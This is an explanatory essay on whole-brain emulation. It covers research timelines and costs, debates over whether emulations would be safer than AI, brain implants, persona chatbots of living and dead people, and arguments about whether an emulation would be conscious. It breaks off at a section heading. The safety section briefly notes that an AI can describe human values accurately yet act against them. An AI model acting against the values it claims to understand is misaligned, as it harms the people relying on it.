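Even the longer figure looks short for a copy of a particular person. Based on the memo's figures, scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes of a type that engineers have not yet perfected, and manufacturers now sell only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The new microscopes would have to be built before the period in the table began. Slow changes of character would also take time to find. At five times human speed, the practical limit in the estimates above, an emulated person would need about ten weeks to live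 through one year. If a fault appeared near the end, the researchers would have to correct the rules and run the test again.

AI might replace some of the laboratory work with simulation. To learn how a synapse changes, researchers would usually grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, fix them at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. Fixing kills the cell, so each cell shows only one moment. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are necessary. With current methods, simulating the molecules of a synapse costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. Clever AI could greatly reduce that cost by finding better algorithms, but it cannot make neurons grow much faster. Researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulation results.

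Schons is more doubtful that AI would help so much. Brain emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. If laboratory work took up half of a 20-year programme, an AI that did everything else instantly would still leave ten years. The memo's estimate is much shorter because it assumes that developers spend around $10 billion and do as much as possible in parallel. The two views differ mainly on how much laboratory work can be done in parallel. AI has already shortened the proofreading of traced neurons, but that is done entirely on a computer.

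### The argument that emulations would be safer

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, argues that AI's lead is a reason to hurry. Andregg wrote that a few laboratories are building opaque AI systems while everyone else hopes those systems will turn out to be aligned, meaning that they will pursue the goals people want them to. An upload would keep the values, memories and relationships of the person it came from. People could also edit uploads and run them faster, so that humans could keep up with AI. Others have suggested copying especially trusted people to work on safety during a dangerous period. Eon would profit if people accepted this argument, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

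Its most attractive premise is that an emulation would have human values without anyone having to work out how to instil them. That holds only if the copy is accurate in the features those values depend on. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so moment-to-moment processing seems fairly robust. Learning and mood are more delicate, and small errors in plasticity or neuromodulation could gradually change an emulated person's character. According to the memo, uploading someone could quite possibly produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

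People whose personalities change usually keep recognisably human values, so a moderately inaccurate emulation might be safer than an AI with strange goals. Errors in the rules for plasticity are a harder problem, because they could push an emulated brain into states that no living brain can enter. Psychiatry would then be little help in predicting what the emulated person would want.

Developers could also study an emulation to learn about human values while they design AI. The memo argues, however, that language models trained on human writing already contain a detailed picture of those values, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. This is a good answer if developers lack information, but not if the problem is the AI's motivation, because an AI can describe human values accurately and still act against them. Schons began working on brain emulation partly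 in the hope that copying human thought into AI would align it with human values, but has become less sure because AI is advancing so fast.

The case for copying trusted people also depends on their staying trustworthy. Evidence about someone's character usually comes from a life with one body, friends, laws and limited power. An emulated person might wake to find thousands of copies of themselves at work, an owner who can pause them, and a world that seems to move at a fifth of its usual speed. Nobody knows how a decent person would behave in that position. Copies would also share their faults, so if one reached a bad conclusion, many others might reach it for the same reasons.

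The memo adds that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain. This advantage is partly temporary, since the operators of an emulation could read every variable in it. But they would still have to learn what the variables mean, which AI researchers have practiced for years on language models. Emulations have the advantage that psychologists know a great deal about how people behave and almost nothing about how a new kind of AI will.

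The weakest premise is that emulations could keep pace with AI. Andregg notes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but the practical limit for an emulation is probably near five times human speed. On the memo's figures, an hour of an emulated expert's work would also cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a living expert at $200 an hour, and the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulated person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper chips would also make the AI cheaper to run.

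Editing the emulation might make it more capable, but it would undermine the reason for trusting it. If a small dose of a drug can change someone's personality, making that person much more intelligent could change it far more, and the people making the edits would be altering a brain they did not design and do not fully understand. Uploads are therefore likely to fall behind AI unless they are changed in ways that may cost them their source's values.

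### Whether pursuing emulation could make AI more dangerous

Bostrom raised a different objection in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Neuroscientists working toward emulation might learn enough about the brain to help others build AI before they know enough to copy a whole brain. Developers could then combine parts of the brain's design into a powerful system they did not understand. It would be as opaque as an emulation but would not have human motives by default. Bostrom thought it would probably be less safe than AI designed from first principles, because designing a system that way usually forces engineers to understand it.

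Some supporters of emulation want part of this to happen. Andregg says one of Eon's aims is to discover the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented", and the Allen Institute suggests that emulation could lead to AI that learns more efficiently. Researchers have already trained networks with the fly's wiring to add numbers and recognise shapes, although those networks are far less capable than ordinary AI.

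The memo estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI. It attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience, with a range of 1 to 10%. The idea of a neural network came from biology, but most recent advances, such as better training methods, did not. The memo puts worldwide spending on the kinds of neuroscience that could help AI at $1 to $2 billion a year, so $100 million is about 7% of one year's total. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives a speedup of 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. If neuroscience accounts for 10% of AI progress and spending is $1 billion a year, the speedup is about four days.

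The reply is convincing for small projects. Even if relevant neuroscience receives only $0.5 billion a year, a figure the memo mentions elsewhere, the central estimate rises to only about two days. The reply is less convincing for the project Bostrom had in mind, a full attempt at human emulation. That might cost $10 billion or more, which at the memo's rate would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks. A proportional calculation also leaves out the possibility that a single discovery changes how people build AI. The memo includes a rough adjustment for this, a 20% chance per decade of a discovery worth five years of progress, which would raise neuroscience's contribution from 3% to 10%. Still, AI has advanced so quickly without copying the brain that this danger looks smaller than it did in 2014.

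Bostrom also compared the risks of emulation arriving before and after advanced AI. If emulations came first, the later arrival of advanced AI might be less dangerous, since people might understand emulations better, emulations might have human motives and the change might be more gradual. But humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one. If AI came first and went well, it could help people manage emulation afterwards.

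The comparison can be written as an inequality. Let A be the risk of catastrophe when AI comes first, E the risk from the arrival of emulations, and B the remaining risk from AI if emulations came before it. Emulation first is safer only if

E + (1 − E) × B < A.

Suppose that A is 20% and that having emulations would halve the danger from AI, so B is 10%. Developing emulation first is then safer only if its arrival carries a risk below about 11%. Nobody can measure these quantities, and Bostrom found the total risk very unclear. He thought developing emulation first should appeal only to people quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI. The comparison has since become less practical, because advanced AI now exists and nobody has emulated even a worm.

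### If the world stopped developing AI

Emulation could still come first if governments halted the development of more capable AI for long enough. According to the memo, this is the only case in which emulations might affect how safely AI arrives. Without a halt, better AI would overtake emulations.

How long the halt must last depends on how capable AI is when the halt begins. If developers had already built general AI and people could still use it for neuroscience, the memo's estimate of a year or somewhat more would apply. Emulation would then arrive after human-level AI but before AI far beyond it. If the halt froze AI at its December 2026 level, emulation would probably take decades, though existing AI tools would shorten some steps.

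That difference matters because halts can fail. If a halt had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 90% chance of outlasting a one-year emulation programme but only a 12% chance of outlasting a 20-year one.

The memo also estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days, because a later AI would redo most of the earlier work. The earlier arrival would matter only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during those nine days. If emulation takes 12 months to build, the chance of that is highest when the halt lasts 12 months on average, and even then it is below 1%. The memo uses 0.3%. It also assumes a 1% chance that emulations turn out to be useful and that countries agree on a halt, and that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives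 a risk reduction of 0.0003 percentage points.

Most of those inputs are guesses. The nine-day figure also depends on general AI eventually doing the work, which wouldn't happen if the halt came early. Human researchers would then have to finish the job with whatever tools they had, and early funding could save months or years. The memo's calculation is therefore a good argument against funding emulation to prepare for a late halt, but a poor guide to the value of that funding if the halt comes early.

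A government that enforced a halt by limiting large clusters would also need to make an exception for emulation, because running one emulated person would take tens of thousands of the chips that companies use for AI. Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody used the exception to train AI.

No such halt was in place in December 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. The safety researcher Paul Christiano went further and called for a pause until AI security and alignment are in much better shape. Either proposal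 might allow more time for safety work, but AI would probably have to stay at its present level for 20 years or more for a human emulation to arrive first.

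## Brain implants and chatbots trained on a person's records

Emulating a human brain is probably decades away, but engineers can already connect a living brain to a computer through implants, which reach only a tiny part of it. Developers can also make chatbots that imitate a particular person's opinions and way of talking without using any data from that person's brain.

### How an implant turns intentions into typing

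A brain-computer interface needs electrodes to pick up brain signals and a decoder to interpret them. The fastest implants have electrodes in the cortex, close enough to individual neurons to detect their spikes. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk in 2016, uses a surgical robot to insert thin threads carrying about 1,000 electrodes. The threads usually go into the area that controls the hand and arm, which stays active even when a spinal injury stops its signals from reaching the muscles.

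The decoder is a program that learns which patterns of spikes go with which intentions. To train it, the user tries to follow a moving dot by hand while the computer counts how often the neurons near each electrode fire. In the simplest decoders, the cursor's speed to the right is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is the firing rate at one electrode and each w is the weight that best fits the training data. One electrode is unreliable, but hundreds together give a usable estimate many times a second. Speech decoders use neural networks, and a language model then replaces unlikely words with likelier ones, so some of the output comes from patterns the model learned from English text.

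Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's announcements updated in October 2026, reports that 21 people had the implant at the end of January, the latest published count. Neuralink's trials are open in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and no regulator has approved the device for general use. Some participants control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Picking one square from a grid of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits.) Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. These figures come from the company and include its best results. The implant's threads partly pulled out of the first patient's brain, but Neuralink reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 people.

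Neuralink is also running a speech trial. In 2023, university teams in California decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute from two people who could no longer speak clearly, getting about one word in four wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute.

These implants don't copy a mind. Even if each of a thousand electrodes recorded one neuron, they would cover about one in 86 million of the brain's neurons, all in a few small patches of cortex. The decoder's weights link spikes to movements or sounds and contain nothing about the user's memories. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Implants might still help to calibrate a later emulation. The neuroscientists surveyed thought a preserved brain was more likely to support an emulation if researchers also had detailed recordings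 from that person's brain cells.

### Writing signals into the brain

Sending information into the brain is harder than reading it out, because a pulse from an electrode activates many nearby cells in a pattern that normal input would rarely produce. Stimulating the brain's touch area can make a person feel pressure on a finger, and stimulating the visual area makes them see spots of light. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a trial to restore sight as upcoming, and the company has put a visual implant into a blind cat.

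A memory prosthesis is meant to replace a damaged connection in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that helps to form new memories. Normally, a region of the hippocampus called CA3 sends signals to one called CA1. The prosthesis records the spikes in CA3, predicts how CA1 should respond and stimulates CA1 in that pattern. In the model that *Memory Prosthesis* describes, each incoming spike adds to a simulated voltage, and the model produces an output spike when the voltage crosses a threshold. Each output spike also changes the voltage afterwards, and the model adds some random noise. Theodore Berger and colleagues tested a chip running this model in rats after chemicals had damaged the link between the two regions. The rats had to remember an item over a delay and then choose a different one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time with the chip and less than 50% without it.

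In the first human trial, eight patients with epilepsy or brain injuries received stimulation based on their own brain activity. According to a 2026 review, *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, the stimulation improved performance by about 35% on a task that required them to remember something briefly and then pick it out. The review adds that nobody yet knows whether the effect holds in larger groups or on other tasks.

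The pattern and timing of the pulses matter, since constant high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often makes memory worse. *Neuroprosthetics* explains that another team improved memory more consistently by stimulating the side of the brain only when software detected that a patient was about to store something badly. That approach improves the brain's general state without supplying any particular memory. Some of the benefit in the eight patients could have had the same cause, so the trial is weak evidence that anyone can write chosen content into a human brain.

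A memory prosthesis is the closest real device to the gradual replacement in Moravec's story of the robot surgeon. But it only predicts the output of one connection, for the few neurons its electrodes reach. It does not reproduce the cells in between, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it is a simulation rather than an emulation. The memories it helps to form stay in the patient's own synapses. Nobody has stored a person's memory on a chip and moved it to another brain or computer.

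### Kurzweil's hope of merging with computers

Some technologists expect people to merge with computers while still alive instead of uploading after death. Ray Kurzweil, an AI researcher at Google, has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of humans and machines by about 2045. In 2026 Kurzweil joined Subsense, a start-up that wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would reach the brain and exchange signals with a magnetic headset. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," Kurzweil said, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. Subsense is still experimenting on mice and hopes to begin human trials as soon as 2027. Musk also hopes to merge people with computers, through Neuralink.

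Kurzweil argues that phones and keyboards slow people down when they use AI, but they may not be the main bottleneck. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people convey or act on information at roughly 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing, perception and memory. A fast typist produces about 10 characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit. If the brain itself sets that limit, more electrodes will not raise it much. The best Neuralink users already control a cursor at close to this rate, which is a great help to someone with paralysis but little more than other people can do with a mouse.

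Kurzweil could reply that an implant might pick up images and half-formed thoughts that never become actions, or deliver knowledge faster than reading does. Nobody has shown that either is possible. Merging with a computer would preserve a person after death only if the computer held that person's memories and character. If it were a general AI system that had worked with them for years, only the AI and its records of them would survive, and the result would be close to a persona model.

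### Building a model of a person from records

Developers usually start with a large language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, then give it information about one person. They can put the person's records into the prompt. If there are too many records to fit, a search system can add only the passages most relevant to the current conversation, a method called retrieval. Developers can also fine-tune the model, adjusting its internal settings until it tends to reproduce the person's past messages.

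Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used the first two methods to build a chatbot of Wellyanto. They collected 434,085 messages from six messaging and dating services, about 39% of them written by Wellyanto, who also took a personality test and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, software added the 50 most relevant chunks of old messages to the prompt, along with the other material. Each reply cost about four cents.

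Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared the methods on ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning better captured how the volunteer chatted, while retrieval better captured opinions and preferences. Combining them worked best.

### How well digital twins match their originals

Researchers often call a persona model of a survey participant a digital twin. The best-known test comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also took a long-running national survey of social attitudes, a personality test and several experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers then asked a language model to answer as each person would, after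 removing questions that overlapped with the material it had seen. A revised version of the study, using the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for the attitude survey:

| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
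| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins were 92% as accurate at predicting people's answers as those people were at repeating them. The better-known figure, from the 2024 version, was 85%. But giving everybody the most common answer scores 75% on this measure, so these percentages make the twins look better than they are. The best twins closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. In games played for real money, the twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did.

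In a harder test, described in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made digital twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, then gave both the people and their twins 164 new questions and tasks. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the twins scored 74.8%, a model that knew only basic demographic facts scored 74.6%, and one that knew nothing about the person scored 73.4%. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged about 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others.

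Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score well while capturing little about its original. If most people dislike a policy, a twin that predicts dislike will usually be right. The researchers subtracted the average answer to each question to isolate individual variation, such as one person's unusual fondness for jazz. When people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of this variation was stable. The twins recovered only about a tenth of the stable variation that was specific to particular questions, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Guessing the average for everyone beat the twins in all four datasets. The twins did contain some information about their originals, because giving each person someone else's twin removed almost all of the twins' predictive power.

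Differences between the questions probably account for some of the gap between Park's results and Peng's. Ahn and colleagues found that twins did far better on support for government policies than on other topics. Park's survey consists largely of social and political attitudes, which tend to go together, so a model can often infer one of a person's views from several others, while something like a taste for jazz is harder to infer.

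Twins also tend to be better informed and more logical than the people they copy. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated an experiment in which people estimate the number of African countries after hearing a misleading figure. With one model, 99.95% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In a vaccine scenario where roughly 45% of people usually refuse, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused, depending on the model. People's mistakes and irrational fears are part of their character, and a language model may not reproduce them.

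Survey results are weak evidence of whether a twin can pass for its original in conversation. Guo and colleagues showed people several replies to the same question, one written by a volunteer and the others by models, and asked which the volunteer was most likely to have written. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the genuine reply first more often than any model's. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, judged one model's replies more likely to be the volunteer's than the real ones.

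Wellyanto and colleagues had friends chat for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners and decide which was Wellyanto. Given the chatbot and another friend pretending to be Wellyanto, they picked the chatbot in 7 of 10 rounds. Given the chatbot and Wellyanto himself, they picked him in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, either result could be chance. Players who identified the chatbot said it used too many emojis and did not argue back when they insulted it. One player who picked the real Wellyanto had noticed his mention of New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The chatbot received the same messages but did not take up the subject.

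### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some mourners already use persona models to talk to people they have lost. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had done so for at least a month. Users chose which memories to enter, leaving some out to protect the dead person's privacy, and corrected the chatbot when it sounded wrong. One told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Another excused a chatbot's memory lapses because the uncle it imitated had been old. Many found comfort, and one woman felt that her grandmother had forgiven her, although she knew it was not real. Some worried about becoming dependent, and their picture of the dead person tended to become kinder over time.

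False memories are a more specific danger. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) recounts how one of these users showed a photograph to a chatbot imitating her grandmother. The chatbot replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf, and she could not tell whether she had forgotten the day or the chatbot had made it up. The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this harm "mnemonic distortion".

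At the University of Colorado Boulder, Jack Manning and Jed Brubaker built chatbots for 16 grieving volunteers, who each talked to the chatbots for 20 minutes. According to HealthDay's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (2026), all 16 said they would do it again, and they strongly preferred a chatbot that spoke as the dead person to one that spoke about that person. One man nearly stopped when the chatbot imitating his stepfather called him "champ", a word his stepfather would never have used.

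Neither study can show whether these chatbots help people recover. The Colorado sessions were short, the Chinese interviews covered people who had chosen to keep using the chatbots, and neither study compared users with similar mourners who did not use them. Recovery matters most for people at risk of prolonged grief disorder, an intense yearning that does not fade. About 10% of bereaved people develop it after a natural death and 49% after a violent or otherwise unnatural one, according to *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*. Some philosophers fear that a chatbot which seems to bring back the dead could make it harder to accept the loss.

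The comfort mourners take from a chatbot is poor evidence that it has the accuracy uploading would require. They supply its memories, correct its manner and then judge the likeness, so it can grow closer to their idea of the person without becoming more accurate.

### How much of a person the records contain

Better models and more complete records might improve the likeness. Martine Rothblatt, a technology executive, argued in the 2014 book *Virtually Human* that people could live on as conscious "mindclones" built largely from their digital records. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists mindclones as available only "in unconscious formats". One way to assess Rothblatt's claim is to compare the amount of information in a person's behaviour with the amount in their brain.

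At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a person's behaviour over 80 years, awake 16 hours a day, comes to about 17 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in a tiny piece of rat hippocampus and found that two synapses joining the same pair of cells, which would have had similar histories, were nearly the same size. The match was close enough for synapses to have about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits each. If human synapses are similar, 170 trillion of them hold about 100 terabytes, some 50,000 times as much as a lifetime of behaviour.

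The same kind of arithmetic gives rough sizes for other records, at 1 bit per character of text. The implant figure assumes 1,000 neurons, each yielding 5 bits a second throughout an 80-year life.

| Record | Rough information content |
|---|---|
| One of Park's two-hour interviews | 5 kilobytes |
| Wellyanto's own messages over about ten years | 1 megabyte |
| A lifetime of behaviour | 2 gigabytes |
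| A lifetime of recordings from an implant | 1.6 terabytes |
| The strengths of a brain's synapses | 100 terabytes |

The synapse figure is uncertain in both directions. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) notes that textbook estimates run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, which would mean 59 to 590 terabytes. The figure also covers only the strengths of synapses. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each synapse came from could take up to 36 more bits per synapse, though less in practice, because most connections are local. The behaviour figure is probably too low, since it counts only choices that affect a task. It includes which key a person hits, for example, but not how hard they hit it or whether they laugh nervously. Even if voice, face and posture added a hundred times as much, the total would be 200 gigabytes.

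The comparison does prove that nobody could work out a brain's synapses from behaviour alone. A record of 17 billion bits can distinguish at most 2^(17 billion) brains, but 800 trillion bits of synaptic strengths allow 2^(800 trillion) possible brains, so an enormous number of different brains would fit any given record equally well.

It does not prove that those brains would belong to noticeably different people. Much of the 100 terabytes may be noise, or detail that could change without affecting anyone's character. Synapses change every day, yet people mostly stay recognisable. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that adults retain only about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, of what they learn. If that is roughly right, a person's memories might fit in a small fraction of the space their synapses provide. A persona model also gets its general knowledge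 of language and human nature from its training, so the records need only supply what distinguishes the person from others. That may be why 5 kilobytes of interview could do so much for Park's twins.

The tests suggest that adding more records of the same kind helps less and less. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Guo's models stopped improving after about eight years of messages. Some of the remaining gap may come from the models, since Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records lacked the necessary information or the models failed to use it.

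Most behaviour is also routine, so a gigabyte of recorded behaviour repeats the same habits many times. Like the diary in the earlier example, it leaves out memories the person never mentioned. Developers can ask about these while the person is alive, but after death they survive only in the brain, if at all.

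## Whether an emulated brain would be conscious

Unlike a persona model, an emulation would reproduce the brain processes behind what a person says, but it might not reproduce the person's experience. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be it, as there is something it is like to have a headache. An emulated person might complain of headaches exactly as the source person did but feel nothing. Whether a conscious emulation would be the same person as its source is a separate question.

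### The functionalist argument

Most people who expect emulations to be conscious rely on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, not on what they are made of. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, compare minds with hearts. Anything that does the job of pumping blood is a heart, whether it consists of muscle, plastic or titanium. Similarly, a functionalist might say that pain is whatever state injuries cause and that makes people wince and want relief. The argument that emulations would be conscious goes like this:

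1. If a system's parts work together as a conscious brain's do, down to some level of detail, the system has the same experiences as that brain.
2. A computer can calculate everything the brain's parts do at that level.
3. The parts of a computer running those calculations really do work together in the same way, so the computer does more than describe a brain.
4. The emulation gets the calculations right.
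5. Therefore, the emulation has the same experiences as a living brain in the same state.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but critics have attacked all four of them.

### Replacing neurons one by one

The best-known defence of premise 1 is a thought experiment in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). It supposes that the premise is false, so that a silicon copy of someone's brain could work exactly as the original does and feel nothing. Surgeons could then turn the person into the copy by replacing neurons one at a time, until none remained, with chips that take in the same electrical and chemical signals and send out the same responses. Because every chip does what its neuron did, the person's behaviour would never change.

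If the person is conscious at the start and the copy is not, experience must disappear at some point during the replacement. If it vanished suddenly when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, they could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth, and no known fundamental law of nature has such jumps.

The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, but Joe sees only pale pink and murky brown. He still raves about the vivid colours, because his brain works as it always did. He also believes what he is saying, if beliefs depend on how the brain works. Joe is rational, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience would not fade.

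The philosopher John Searle suggested another outcome, in which the patient realises with horror that she is going blind but hears her own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could produce the horror. Her remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as they would if she could see the object.

This leaves open whether the copy might experience blue where the original experienced red. Suppose it does, and that surgeons replace a tenth of the brain at a time. Ten changes too small to notice could not turn red into blue, so at least one step must make a difference large enough to notice. The surgeons could build the chips for that tenth as a backup circuit and fit a switch, much like the button in Moravec's story. Each time they flipped it, an apple in front of the person would switch between looking red and looking blue, but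 the person would notice nothing. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case.

Chalmers makes three assumptions:

- Each chip matches its neuron in enough detail to preserve everything the person is disposed to do. If other kinds of brain cell matter, the surgeons replace those accurately too.
- People's beliefs depend on how their brains work.
- A conscious person who is thinking clearly cannot be badly wrong about their own experience.

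The last assumption is the most doubtful. Some blind people insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not. But all the evidence that clear-headed people judge their experiences correctly comes from people with ordinary brains. Someone who thinks that neurons produce experience because of what they are made of would expect those judgments to fail once chips replace the neurons. Chalmers claims only that rejecting premise 1 has stranger consequences than accepting it, not that he has proved it. That seems right, but consciousness is already strange, so strange consequences may not be a strong reason to reject a view.

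### When the replacement does not match

Chalmers's argument applies to an emulation only if it meets the first of those assumptions. Because synapses change with use, a matching replacement has to change as its neuron would have. If an emulation had the wrong rules for plasticity and came to behave differently than the brain would have, premise 4 would be false, and the thought experiment would give no reason to think the emulation was conscious.

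An emulation that could not learn might still be conscious. In 1953 surgeons removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he was clearly conscious. Other errors could be more serious. The anaesthetic propofol strengthens certain inhibitory synapses, and in large enough doses it removes consciousness. An emulation with a similar error throughout its brain might feel nothing, but it would also be unresponsive, so its operators would know that something was wrong.

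*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a formula for how much errors in an emulation could change its experience. If two systems differ in organisation by less than ε, and experience changes by at most L for each unit of difference, their experiences differ by less than L × ε. The formula assumes that experience depends on organisation and never changes abruptly. Nobody knows the value of L, and there is no agreed way to measure either kind of difference, so we cannot yet use the formula to work out how accurate an emulation must be.

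### Whether a computer can do everything a neuron does

Premise 2 is true if a computer can calculate the behaviour of any physical system to any desired accuracy. Most scientists assume this holds for brains, but nobody has proved it. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks consciousness depends on quantum processes that no computer can calculate, and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff has suggested that they occur in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such quantum states would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds. The fastest relevant events in neurons take about 10⁻³ seconds, ten billion times longer. Hameroff and others dispute the calculation, and some researchers report quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, but those findings are contested.

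Brains might also use quantities with infinitely many decimal places, which a digital computer has to round. Networks with infinitely precise connections could in theory compute things that no digital computer can. But real synapses are noisy, so it is hard to see how a brain could use the hundredth decimal place.

The biologist Jaeger objects to premise 2 for a different reason in *The Cyborg Myth*, a 2026 essay that Flux published as *The myth of mind uploading*. Jaeger argues that scientists describe the brain as a pattern of spikes because that is useful, and that believers in uploading then mistake the pattern for the mind itself.

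The essay also criticizes Chalmers's argument about gradually replacing neurons, which resembles the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. A new plank can do the old one's job equally well because that job is fixed, but a neuron grows, repairs itself and makes its own parts, and its responses depend on its history and surroundings. Jaeger argues that nobody could list in advance everything a neuron might do, even in principle. A cell's proteins maintain its internal chemistry, and that chemistry makes new proteins fold into working shapes, so neither process can exist or be defined without the other. Jaeger concludes that a cell lacks the fixed set of possible states that a program would need.

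Jaeger says that the replacement argument assumes neurons communicate only by spikes. Chalmers's chips also handle chemical signals, so this objection is unfair to him, but it is reasonable against emulations that model little besides spikes. If no chip could match a neuron, premise 2 would be false, but premise 1 might still be true. Mogensen similarly argues in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have the right organisation.

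Even if Jaeger is right about cells, emulations might still be conscious. An emulation only has to do one of the things the source's brain could have done. Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate a cell's behaviour and denies only that they can capture all its possible futures. To show that an emulation would feel nothing, Jaeger would have to explain why experience depends on the possibilities a simulation leaves out. The objection is stronger for an emulation that runs for years, because growth and learning would then matter more.

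### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle objects mainly to premise 3. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce a mind. He imagined sitting in a room and following English instructions for arranging Chinese symbols. His answers would convince people outside that he understood Chinese, but he would understand none of it. To cover brain simulations, he imagined a man opening and closing valves in water pipes arranged like the synapses of a Chinese speaker. Neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, he argued. Searle thought that brains produce minds through their physical powers, much as stomachs digest food, and that a computer simulation of a stomach doesn't digest anything.

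A functionalist can reply that the man is only one component of the system, and nobody expects a single component to understand Chinese. Chalmers adds that intuition is a poor guide here, since a hundred billion neurons seem no more likely than a system of pipes to produce experience, yet they do.

Chandaria and colleagues respond to Searle's comparison between simulating a brain and simulating digestion. A simulated hurricane doesn't get the computer wet, because a hurricane consists of wind and water, which the program leaves out. But a simulated calculator does add, because adding consists of getting from the inputs to the right output by the right steps. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like a hurricane or more like arithmetic, and Searle's examples don't settle that.

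Searle could still say that numbers in a computer's memory stand for a neuron's voltage only because programmers interpret them that way. With a clever enough interpretation, one could match the changing states of a rock to any program. Kanai and Ma therefore require a system's states to affect what happens next, however an observer interprets them. A running emulation can meet this test, since changing the number stored for one neuron's voltage changes the numbers the computer later calculates for other neurons. If the computer only played back a recording of the emulation's states, changing a number in one frame would not affect the next frame, which comes straight from the disk. On this view the recording would not be conscious, even though it shows the same sequence of states.

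### Consciousness as physical causal structure

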